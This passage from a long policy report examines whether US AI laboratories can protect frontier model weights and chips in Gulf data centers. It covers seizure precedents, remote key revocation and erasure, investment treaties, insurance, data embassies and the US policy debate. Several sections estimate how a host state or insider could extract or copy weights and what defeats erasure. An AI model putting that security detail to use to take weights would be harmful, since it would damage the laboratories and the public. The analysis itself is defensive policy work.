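0.95³ = 86 percent still working

By then, newer chips might also have made the site uncompetitive.

The Danone and Carlsberg cases are better precedents for the loss of know-how. Carlsberg withdrew its Russian unit's licenses to use its brands in October 2023, but the unit's brewers still knew how to make the beer. Russian authorities also detained two of the unit's senior employees that November. If a laboratory withdrew a license from a partner that held a readable copy of its model, the partner could likewise still use the model, and the laboratory's local staff might face similar pressure.

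### Nexperia and the limits of control from headquarters

The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister intervened in the company under a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods. The minister could block or reverse company decisions, but normal production could continue, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The order could last a year at most, according to *Government intervention* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

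A Dutch court separately suspended Nexperia's chief executive and, as All About Industries reported, temporarily transferred the voting rights on 99 of 100 shares to an independent party. Wingtech kept legal title but lost most of its control. Wingtech calls the court-appointed managers' conduct de facto expropriation in Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. A tribunal might disagree, because the measures are temporary and the Dutch authorities cite a public purpose.

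The minister suspended the order after 50 days, citing progress in talks with China (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The court's measures remained in place. Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three others, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). The court-appointed officials now plan to find out whether investors would buy a stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

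The Dutch measures were effective at Nexperia's headquarters but not in its Chinese operations. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* says that the Chinese operations stopped following headquarters' instructions in October 2025. They have since been testing Chinese suppliers of wafers, the silicon discs from which they make chips. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports that the Dutch side had stopped supplying wafers and that Wingtech's revenue fell 94 percent in the first half of 2026. The wafer cutoff probably caused only part of that fall, because Wingtech had also lost control of Nexperia's business outside China.

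Cutting off computer access disrupted the Chinese operations but did not bring them back under control. Employees' accounts were blocked in March 2026. By the end of August, the Chinese operations had a new business software system and controlled all the data, according to company filings relayed by Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*. The claim comes from one side of the dispute, through a Chinese state newspaper, but a recovery in about five months is plausible.

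In the Gulf, the US company, like Nexperia's headquarters, would control accounts, software and spare parts, while the host would have the machines and the local staff. Blocking accounts could disrupt the site for months, but it would protect the weights only if the company did so before anyone there had a readable copy.

### Remote revocation and erasure

One way a laboratory can respond remotely to the seizure of a data center is revocation, which means refusing to release the decryption key again. The encrypted files stay at the site, and the laboratory can restore access later if the alarm was false. Revocation needs no connection to the site, but it does not affect machines that have already loaded the model.

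Erasure removes the weights from those machines, so it needs a working connection or software that acts by itself. A sensible sequence would be:

1. The key server stops releasing keys to the site.
2. The control plane orders every machine to overwrite the weights in its memory and switch off.
3. The laboratory destroys the site's data keys, including any copies in local security modules.
4. Staff abroad treat every machine that has not confirmed the order as captured.

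The first step can take seconds, but several things can defeat the rest:

- The host cuts the outside connection before the order arrives.
- Someone has already saved a key or an unencrypted copy, perhaps during a repair.
- An intruder has altered the software so that it reports an erasure that did not happen.
- Nobody with the authority to shut down the site is available, or that person waits for more evidence.

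The host's courts could also forbid erasing the weights. In the Nexperia dispute, a Chinese court barred Wingtech's opponents from disposing of certain intellectual property and other assets, according to Global Times. A Dutch court then ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech insists that the Dutch ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

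A laboratory could face the same kind of conflict. If a court in Abu Dhabi ordered it to preserve everything at a site, engineers in California could still send the erasure command, but the laboratory's employees in the UAE might be punished for it. The laboratory should therefore decide in advance who may give the command, and preferably choose people who live outside the host country.

### What a state would hold in four cases

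The table separates the three things a state might want from a hypothetical site with 1,400 racks, about 100,000 chips and one closed US model.

| Situation | Chips | Customer data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks off, keys abroad | Usable, perhaps after changes to locked software | Unreadable, unless the customer's keys are within reach | Unreadable files |
| Racks running when troops enter | Usable | Some readable in memory; stored files depend on the keys | Possibly recoverable |
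| Local operator already has the keys | Already in local hands | Readable, unless customers keep separate keys | Readable |
| US staff had an hour's warning | Mostly usable | Unreadable if staff shut everything down and the keys are out of reach | Unreadable if staff shut everything down and the keys are abroad |

**Racks switched off, keys abroad**

The state gets a large amount of hardware and a set of encrypted files. Guessing a 256-bit key is hopeless. Even a machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about this long to try them all:

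2²⁵⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸ = about 10⁵⁹ seconds, or more than 10⁵¹ years

The state might still store the drives in case the key leaks later. The chips are useful immediately if they accept ordinary software, but if the US operator has locked the servers to its own signed software, engineers may have to replace some boards first.

The state could also try to sell the chips. Brookings notes that standalone Nvidia chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is harder to steal. A GB300 rack weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so it is awkward to move in one piece. A state that wanted to use the chips itself could leave them in place.

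**Racks running when troops enter**

In this case the state would keep the power on, cut the outside network connection and bring in specialists to attack the chips' memory. It might also be able to use the model immediately by sending questions through the normal interface, without reading the weights. This access would last until the machines restarted or a safeguard shut them down.

Every rack holds the same model, so a failed attempt at extraction may cost the state only one rack. Suppose an attempt on one rack has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and the attempts are independent:

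1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰ = about 75 percent

The assumption that the attempts are independent is doubtful. The specialists could fail 1,400 times if the hardware has no usable flaw, but they may need only a few attempts if they find one. Having many racks helps most when attempts fail by accident, such as when a technician damages a board or sets off a tamper sensor.

**A local operator that already has the keys**

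No troops are necessary in this case. A manager can order an employee to copy the weights. At 2 GB per second, a fast portable drive could take 1 TB in about eight minutes:

1,000 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 500 seconds

A formal seizure would gain the host state almost nothing, because a sovereign firm already has the machines. It would also alert the laboratory, which would then stop sending new models. A host that wanted the weights would do better to leave the site's legal status unchanged. Revocation would come too late to protect the weights, and erasing them would depend on the operator's cooperation.

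**US staff with an hour's warning**

An hour's warning of a seizure is enough for the operator to protect the model weights if the encryption keys are held abroad and the staff have rehearsed the shutdown. Staff can order the machines to clear their memory and shut down within minutes, which leaves the state with switched-off racks and encrypted files.

The staff could not destroy much by hand. With 100 drives in each rack, 20 people would have about half a second per drive:

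20 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 140,000 drives = 0.5 seconds

Overwriting the drives might also take too long. Overwriting 8 TB drives at 2 GB per second takes 67 minutes, even if all of them are overwritten at once. Destroying the encryption keys takes seconds, so encrypting the drives matters more here than having shredders.

Secrets are hard to destroy in a hurry, as the crew of a US Navy surveillance plane found in April 2001. They had less than an hour between colliding with a Chinese fighter and being detained on Hainan island. They smashed equipment and threw documents out of the plane, but a US review found that a good deal of secret material had survived.

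Staff may also hesitate to destroy the keys if doing so would make customers' files on the same machines unreadable, such as a hospital's only copy of its records. The operator should encrypt the weights with separate keys, so that it can destroy those keys without affecting customers' files.

### Investment treaties and arbitration

Investment treaties usually let a foreign investor bring a claim directly against the host state. The OECD's *Modernising the UAE's investment treaties* describes them as a layer of security on top of domestic law. US companies lack this protection in both Gulf states, at least when they invest directly from the United States.

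| Instrument | United States and UAE | United States and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral investment treaty | None | None |
| Trade and investment framework agreement | Signed in 2004; not in force, according to UNCTAD | In force since 2003 |
| ICSID Convention on investment disputes | Both are members | Both are members |
| New York Convention on enforcing arbitration awards | Both are members | Both are members |

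UNCTAD's *United Arab Emirates* lists 126 bilateral investment treaties, including some that have ended or never took effect, and UNCTAD's *Saudi Arabia* lists 26. Neither includes a treaty with the United States. The framework agreements are not a substitute for one, because agreements of this kind normally set up regular talks and give investors no right to compensation.

A company can sue a member country at ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, only if both sides also consent in writing. If no treaty gives the state's consent, a US company would need a local law that does, or an arbitration clause in a contract with the state.

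Government support for a company's contract does not make the contract a treaty. After Iran nationalized its oil industry, Britain brought the company's case to the International Court of Justice. The court ruled in 1952 that it had no jurisdiction, partly because the oil concession was only a contract between Iran and the company. A government trying to enforce the Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, which is between two companies, could face a similar difficulty.

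A US company can try to obtain treaty protection by investing through a subsidiary in a country that has an investment treaty with the host state. Singapore and the Belgium–Luxembourg union have treaties in force with both Gulf states, while Britain has one only with the UAE. The Dutch treaty with the UAE dates from 2013 but has not taken effect. The company would have to set up the subsidiary before a dispute was foreseeable, and some treaties exclude subsidiaries that do no real business in the country where they are set up. There is no public information on whether the US operators have done this for their Gulf sites.

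Even with a treaty, an investor may not get a decision on the merits. In July 2025 a tribunal declined jurisdiction over a claim against the UAE that included direct expropriation, according to UNCTAD. The investor has asked for an annulment. Another investor sued under the UAE's treaty with Sweden after the UAE failed to renew his residence permit. A host could also use its power over residence permits against a data center's staff.

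Willis Towers Watson, an insurance broker, judged the risk of expropriation in Saudi Arabia low in 2024. The kingdom's new investment law also offers some protection, allowing expropriation only in the public interest, after a final court ruling and with fair compensation. These conditions are useful in an ordinary commercial dispute, but the court belongs to the state seeking the property. The law covers the investment and doesn't necessarily protect secrets within it, such as model weights.

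The US government could also take up a company's claim itself. It has no duty to do so, and it would normally expect the company to try the local courts first. It might prefer to settle quietly if it needed the host's help in a war.

### Political-risk insurance

An operator can insure its equipment against expropriation. Policies typically have a waiting period, often about six months, to establish that the loss is permanent. The insurer then pays up to an agreed limit and may try to recover the money from the state.

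The aircraft owners' experience in Russia suggests that payment can take much longer. Some owners began reaching settlements in 2023, but others had to sue their insurers. A London court ruled for several of these owners in June 2025, more than three years after Russia kept the planes.

Insurance works well for chips, which have a purchase price and a known owner. A policy that covers lost property may pay nothing for copied weights, because the laboratory still has them. No policy for the large Gulf sites appears to be public, so it is not known whether any covers stolen information.

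### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of computers that one state keeps in another, with some of the legal protections the host grants a foreign embassy. Estonia agreed in 2017 to set up the first one in Luxembourg. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government databases there, in a data center owned by the Luxembourg state. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the protected rooms without Estonia's permission, and the equipment and data are exempt from search and seizure.

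Estonia's main concern was an attack on its own territory, and it trusted Luxembourg, a fellow member of the EU and NATO, to protect the copies of its public records stored there. A US laboratory in the Gulf would be seeking protection against the host itself. The records also belong to the Estonian state, whereas the weights of a US model belong to a private company.

The Emirati and Saudi "digital embassy" proposals that CSIS describes are broader because they would also cover foreign companies. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would create several kinds of "data hub", some for foreign governments and others for private companies' customers.

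An agreement of this kind would help a US operator because a local judge could no longer issue a routine search order for the data hall, and a forced entry would become a dispute with Washington as well as with the company. To protect weights, the agreement would have to name them. It should also cover inspections, court orders against erasure, and pressure on local staff.

Legal protection would still depend on the host's willingness to respect it. Iran was legally bound to protect the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, but it allowed militants to hold American staff for 444 days. The International Court of Justice ruled for the United States in 1980, but the hostages were held for another eight months.

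### The host's reasons not to seize

The precedents support Chavez's warning, published by CSET, that a host's sovereignty over physical assets may override US influence. Djibouti kept its terminal and Russia kept its planes, regardless of the contracts. The warning applies less to weights, because a host may control the whole site and still fail to obtain them.

A Gulf government that openly seized a site would lose a lot, most immediately the supply of chips for everything it has yet to build. It would also gain little if, as seems likely, G42 already owns the buildings and the chips. The seizure would then add mainly US software and the model weights, which encryption might keep out of reach.

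The UAE also relies on the United States for its defense. Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2025) describes the country as a "major defense partner" that hosts US military personnel and buys US missile defenses and combat aircraft. These weapons need American parts and support, and Iran's attacks in 2026 have made them more important. Saudi Arabia similarly depends on US weapons.

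Both states have money at stake too. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years in areas including AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing, according to the U.S.-UAE Business Council (2025). Kurdistan24's *U.S., UAE Deepen Economic and Tech Partnership at Eleventh Policy Dialogue* reports that the pledge came up again in official talks in Abu Dhabi.

Washington could respond to a seizure by freezing Emirati or Saudi assets. It froze about $12 billion of Iran's assets after the 1979 takeover of the US embassy in Tehran, and the 1981 settlement used some of that money to pay American claimants through a special tribunal. Much of the $1.4 trillion is promised future spending, which the United States could not freeze, but the Emirati and Saudi sovereign funds already have large American holdings.

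The same ties also make retaliation costly for the United States. The Congressional Research Service put US trade with the UAE at $39 billion in 2025, with a US surplus of $23 billion, which implies about $31 billion in US exports. Chavez argues that Gulf financing may draw US AI companies closer to Emirati and Saudi priorities and could influence US policy. Companies that depend on Gulf money might lobby Washington for a quiet settlement.

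In normal times, these incentives make an unprovoked seizure by either government unlikely. They would be much weaker in a crisis that had already ended US support. Russia kept the leased planes after sanctions had cut off its access to new ones, so it had less to lose. If Washington stopped chip deliveries and froze assets first, a Gulf government might reason the same way.

China could also make a break with Washington less damaging for both Gulf states. CSIS calls China a viable alternative supplier for them, with less advanced chips but fewer export restrictions. If Chinese chips improve, the threat of losing American ones will be a weaker deterrent.

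## The dispute over placing US frontier compute in the Gulf

Even if an open seizure is unlikely, US companies and officials have to decide whether to put their most advanced computing in the Gulf. Opponents want to keep the largest sites in the United States. Others would build in the region on strict terms, and still others would sell there as widely as possible to keep China out. The host governments want access that Washington can't withdraw.

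### Opponents: keep the largest sites at home

In late 2024, before the biggest Gulf agreements, Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that he expected model weights to be "significantly harder to adequately secure" abroad. Transformer also interviewed Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Pilz thought China would find it "a lot easier" to steal models trained abroad, partly because US agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft there. He added that a Gulf state could help China without any theft, by renting it computing power or by training models and passing them on.

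Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, a US research organization, make a broader case in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, published in Foreign Policy a few days before President Trump's Gulf trip in May 2025. They warn that unlimited chip exports would leave a vital technology at the mercy of autocratic governments with growing ties to China. They point to joint Chinese and Emirati air force exercises in Xinjiang and to both Gulf states' record of spying on US citizens. Phillips-Robins advised the Biden administration's commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, when her department was restricting chip sales to the Gulf.

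They would let US companies build some data centers with local firms such as G42, but not their largest and most advanced ones. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and chipmaking, and would let US officials check where and how US systems were used.

### Conditional supporters: build abroad on American terms

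In *Global Compute and National Security*, Janet Egan (2025) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organization, draws a similar line but is more supportive of the partnerships. She would keep the training of the most advanced (frontier) models in the United States and its closest allies, and give other partners computing power below that level. She recommends working with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centers, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in AI computing. She thinks relying too heavily on restrictions may alienate allies, some of which already want computing that doesn't depend on US companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk, supported the report.

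Chavez thinks the Gulf agreements could become prototypes for later partnerships if they include security, transparency and accountability. He warns that the opportunity may be shrinking as China improves its chips and expands its cloud services abroad. CSET, which published his study, started with a large grant from Open Philanthropy.

These supporters disagree with Carnegie's Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy less than the titles of their papers suggest. Winter-Levy commented on drafts of Egan's report, and Egan commented on a later Carnegie paper. Both sides would allow some US-run sites in the Gulf and keep the most advanced training elsewhere. They differ mainly over bargaining. Egan worries that the United States will lose influence by offering too little, while Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think the Gulf states need US chips badly enough to accept harder terms.

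### Promoters: fill the market before China does

The Trump administration puts more weight on market share. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, has said the government has a duty to promote America's lead as well as protect it. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI when the Gulf agreements were announced, argued that countries refused American chips would turn to the Chinese company Huawei. He played down the risk of smuggling, saying that a server rack weighs about two tons and an inspector can count the racks. Counting racks is a good way to detect missing chips, but it would not detect someone copying a model, which doesn't require moving any hardware.

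Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the assumptions behind the Diffusion Rule fundamentally flawed and wants American technology to become the world's standard. Nvidia would profit directly from the extra sales.

Kratsios gave more detail on the government's export program at a 2026 summit in India. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, the program will offer financing through bodies such as the Export-Import Bank and connect partner countries' leading AI companies to US technology. In the Gulf, those companies would presumably include G42 and Humain, so the program could support host-operated sites as well as US-operated ones.

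Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organization to which the UAE has been a major donor, sees the Gulf as a base for serving Asia and Africa with US technology. Soliman (2025) argues that China will quickly fill the gap if Washington turns away from the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had already argued in May 2025 that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for its own needs, let alone export them on a large scale. That may become less true. Egan notes that China is investing close to $100 billion in chip production through a single state fund.

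### Hosts: access that Washington can revoke

The Gulf governments want to sell computing power as well as buy it. In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips. The UAE intends to run the region's AI anyway*, an Emirati writer says the UAE wants its whole region to rent computing power there. The writer calls this the country's most ambitious bet and "the one most likely to fail". Saudi officials described Humain's first site as a sovereign asset.

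Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two British academics, make the fullest case for worrying about dependence in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft that has not been peer reviewed. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defense and that the United States has shown it can cut off this access. Their argument applies to every country without a frontier laboratory.

Their main evidence is an episode from June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access without notice. The department exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and international access to the more widely used model returned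 on July 1.

Storing the weights in Abu Dhabi would not have protected the UAE from this order. A US company that controlled the keys and logins could still have withdrawn the model. Full independence would require a readable copy of the weights under local control, which is what US laboratories most want to prevent.

The episode also shows a limit to the freedom laboratories have under the chip rules. The Commerce Department has removed its general control on weights, but it could still stop a particular laboratory from sending a particular model to the Gulf, because the broader legal powers it used for the June letter remain in place.

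Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries run published models on machines they control, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Such models are useful but weaker. In a British and American government test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes another hedge, in which the UAE accepts US conditions on G42 while investing in the French AI company Mistral.

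### What Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have said

Microsoft has been the most specific. It has discussed a "vault within a vault" for weights, and in November 2025 it said it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. Chips need a model's weights to run the model, so this is strong evidence that some closed weights are in the country. But Microsoft did not list the models, and "access" could include passing some requests to machines elsewhere.

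OpenAI has made general promises about protecting its models abroad but has been less clear about which weights it will store in the UAE. Its agreement with the oil company ADNOC implies that at least one of its models will run there. Transformer reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed building data centers with the UAE before 2025 and turned to sites in the United States after US officials objected.

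In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would seek Gulf investment. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, because they could give authoritarian governments military power or leverage over democracies. That objection does not rule out running finished models in the region, so it would not conflict with Microsoft's use of its Emirati machines if Microsoft does run Anthropic's models on them.

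### How much a US operator reduces the risk of theft

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who oppose placing US frontier compute in the Gulf, write that limited chip sales pose fewer risks when US companies run the data centers. A US operator can keep the host from getting the encryption keys and administrator access, which removes the easiest ways to copy a model.

Pilz's point about investigators is harder to answer. If someone stole weights from a data center in Virginia, the FBI could search the building and question everyone who worked there. In Abu Dhabi, it would need help from the UAE government, which might itself be a suspect. US engineers in Seattle could study the login records, but they couldn't force a contractor in Abu Dhabi to talk.

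Neither Mahmood nor Pilz estimated how much greater the risk would be. The size of the difference matters because a laboratory's weights are already exposed at every site that holds them.

**Example: adding an eleventh site**

Suppose a laboratory keeps its newest model at ten US sites, each with a 1 percent chance of theft in a year. Assume also that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is:

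1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 percent

| Eleventh site | Its own yearly risk | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1% | 10.5% |
| Gulf, US-operated | 3% | 12.3% |
| Gulf, host-operated with local keys | 30% | 36.7% |

These risk figures are invented, but they illustrate why the two sides would have to agree on how much protection US operation offers against the host. If a US-run Gulf site is only three times as risky as an American one, choosing it adds less than two percentage points to the total risk. An opponent who thinks US operation offers little protection against a determined host would put the site's risk much closer to 30 percent.

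Brookings also warns that someone with secret access could manipulate an AI system instead of stealing it. A US operator can reduce this risk by regularly checking the stored weights against a digital fingerprint of the original. This would detect a changed file, but not necessarily a change made in a running machine's memory.

### Whether training needs separate rules

Egan and the Carnegie paper would both restrict training more than inference. This would affect users little. Training can happen almost anywhere, as Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*, so companies could keep it in the United States and still serve Gulf customers from nearby sites.

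Such a rule would protect a laboratory's know-how and unfinished models but do much less to protect finished weights, which inference sites also hold. A government mainly worried about stolen weights would also need to decide which finished models may go abroad and how soon after release.

Inference is also becoming part of research. Brookings counts research inference as part of developing frontier models, so a ban on training alone would not cover some of the most sensitive work.

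Enforcement is another problem because the same chips can handle both training and inference. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, drawing roughly 130 to 180 MW, as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could hold about 87,000 GB300s, close to that size, even if its owners intended it only for inference.

An inspector could not tell from counting racks whether they were used to train a model or serve customers, and would need the operator's records of what the machines had run. Washington can demand those records more easily from Oracle or Microsoft than from G42, which is a further argument for US operation. The July 2026 rule for the UAE does not limit the number of chips, so it does not enforce the ceilings that Egan and the Carnegie paper call for.

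### Whether power shortages force companies abroad

Transformer cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organization, that AI data centers worldwide would need another 130 GW by 2030, while US generation would grow by only 30 GW. The comparison overstates the US shortfall because it sets global demand against American supply. Still, Tim Fist, who co-wrote the forecast, thought the United States could probably build only a few 5 GW data centers by 2030, even with government help.

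A later Carnegie study, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), found that the United States was still one of the best places to build. It modeled a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries, using mostly public data. Leaving aside the war, it estimated 22 months from project approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 months in the United States. OpenAI started the first phase of its Texas site in 13 months.

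In their model, a one-year delay costs a US site about $543 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. Even so, the UAE's total advantage over the United States is only about 3.5 percent of that value. A 5 percent rise in revenue would be worth more than twice that advantage, so having customers matters more than where the site is located.

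The model may understate the Gulf's appeal because it assumes that companies pay for construction with their own cash. For a laboratory that needs outside investors, Gulf capital may be a bigger attraction than finishing construction two months sooner.

American politics could also change the ranking. In July 2026 New York's governor signed the first statewide moratorium on permits for large data centers, according to the Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*. After the November elections, Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, predicted that developers would move to less suitable states and wait longer for electricity. Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, propose partnerships abroad.

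If US projects took a year longer, the Carnegie model would rank the United States fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. A domestic shortage would therefore be a good reason to build abroad, but not necessarily in the Gulf, since Finland and Canada are both NATO allies. The promoters' best reply is that the model covers only 100 MW, and Finland and Canada would have to match the UAE's speed at several gigawatts.

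### Who gains leverage

Some supporters of the Gulf agreements see them mainly as a source of American influence. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the agreements could tie the Gulf states more closely to US technology and steer Gulf money into American AI. A War on the Rocks article similarly argues that whoever builds first sets the standards and creates the dependencies.

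Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy fear that the United States could come to depend on Gulf computing as it once did on Gulf oil, a dependence it spent decades trying to reduce. CSIS thinks the comparison is limited because AI computing also depends on chips and software that the Gulf does not control. A Gulf embargo on computing would therefore be less powerful than an oil embargo, though it could still cause serious disruption.

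**Example: one gigawatt or five**

Suppose a US laboratory has 9 GW of computing elsewhere and 1 GW in Abu Dhabi. If the host shut the site down, the laboratory would lose a tenth of its computing. If it later expanded to 5 GW there, it would lose:

5 ÷ (9 + 5) = 36 percent

The Carnegie study estimates that a new 100 MW site can earn nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, the loss would grow from nearly $2 billion to nearly $10 billion a month, and replacing the site in the United States might take two years. The host would lose rent and future customers, but might accept that during a serious dispute.

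The United States has the most leverage before the chips arrive. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, proposed judging the agreements by whether Trump had used America's "considerable leverage" to reduce the risks. The July 2026 rule reduced that leverage by letting approved companies import chips without a license for each shipment, though the deadline for G42 preserves some of it.

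The United States can also weaken its leverage by using it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June 2026 order with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A Gulf state that expects to lose access to US models has a similar reason to invest in alternatives, including Chinese ones.

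### What the 2026 war changed

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers drew attention to a danger that the earlier debate had largely overlooked. Iran also named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible targets and threatened Stargate UAE, but had not carried out that threat by June, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Brookings points out that no agreement with the host can guarantee a site's physical safety. If the United States came to depend on Gulf training sites, it might also have to commit to defending them, just as its dependence on Taiwan's chip factories has encouraged it to commit to defending Taiwan.

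Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war might affect the value of a 100 MW site in the UAE:

| Scenario | Construction delay | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 1% | 7.8% lower |

They call these estimates highly uncertain. Fighting has broken out repeatedly since February, which fits the prolonged scenario better. But the first phase of Stargate UAE seems to have been delayed by only about three months, less than even the short-war scenario assumes. Work on it was well advanced when the war began, so later phases may be delayed more.

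The scenarios also leave out the cost of walls and other protection. At the 5 to 7 percent of construction cost quoted earlier, and Epoch AI's price for Stargate UAE, protecting 100 MW would cost:

$3.79 billion × 5 to 7 percent = $190 million to $265 million

The UAE's peacetime advantage is worth about $350 million for a site of the same size, so the cost of protection alone could use up more than half of it.

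After the March strikes, some in Washington wanted to move AI work out of the Gulf. Foreign Policy's *Iranian attacks need not change the Gulf's AI ambitions* replied that they were wrong to assume nobody knows how to build such infrastructure in contested territory. The Gulf states have run oil and gas plants under threat for decades, but data centers carry an added risk that an emergency crew could copy the model weights and take them away.

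The war seems to have changed the argument about interruption more than the argument about theft, and it has made Gulf sites harder to protect. It also brought Washington and Abu Dhabi closer. The United States eased its chip rules the same year, partly to reward the UAE for its support, and the sites became easier to supply as a result.

### Congress and the Brookings project

The agreements divided Congress along unusual lines. The Cipher Brief reported that technology executives were at odds with national security specialists and China hawks in both parties. Some critics feared that companies would build in the Gulf instead of in the United States. The analyst Adamson later told Broadband Breakfast that slow chip approvals reflected hesitancy in Congress and the administration. Soliman thought uncertainty about US policy was the bigger problem.

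The main bills have concentrated on chips:

- The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.
- The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority over those in China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its defense bill in October 2025, but the final law left it out.
- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to people who use chips over the internet.

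These measures could help the government find diverted chips or stop Chinese companies from renting chips, but they would not determine who holds the encryption keys in Abu Dhabi or whether an AI lab may store its newest weights there.

In an August 2026 scoping paper, Brookings proposes replacing the general argument about building abroad with narrower decisions. It argues that the risk depends on whether a US or foreign company operates the site, what work the site does, and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. By that reasoning, a US-operated data center running inference on last year's model could be acceptable in a country where a host-operated training site would not be.

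The paper does not yet assign weights to the factors. Brookings plans to publish further studies over nine months, including a way to compare the risks and options for reducing them. That schedule runs to about May 2027, a month after G42's current approval to receive US chips expires.
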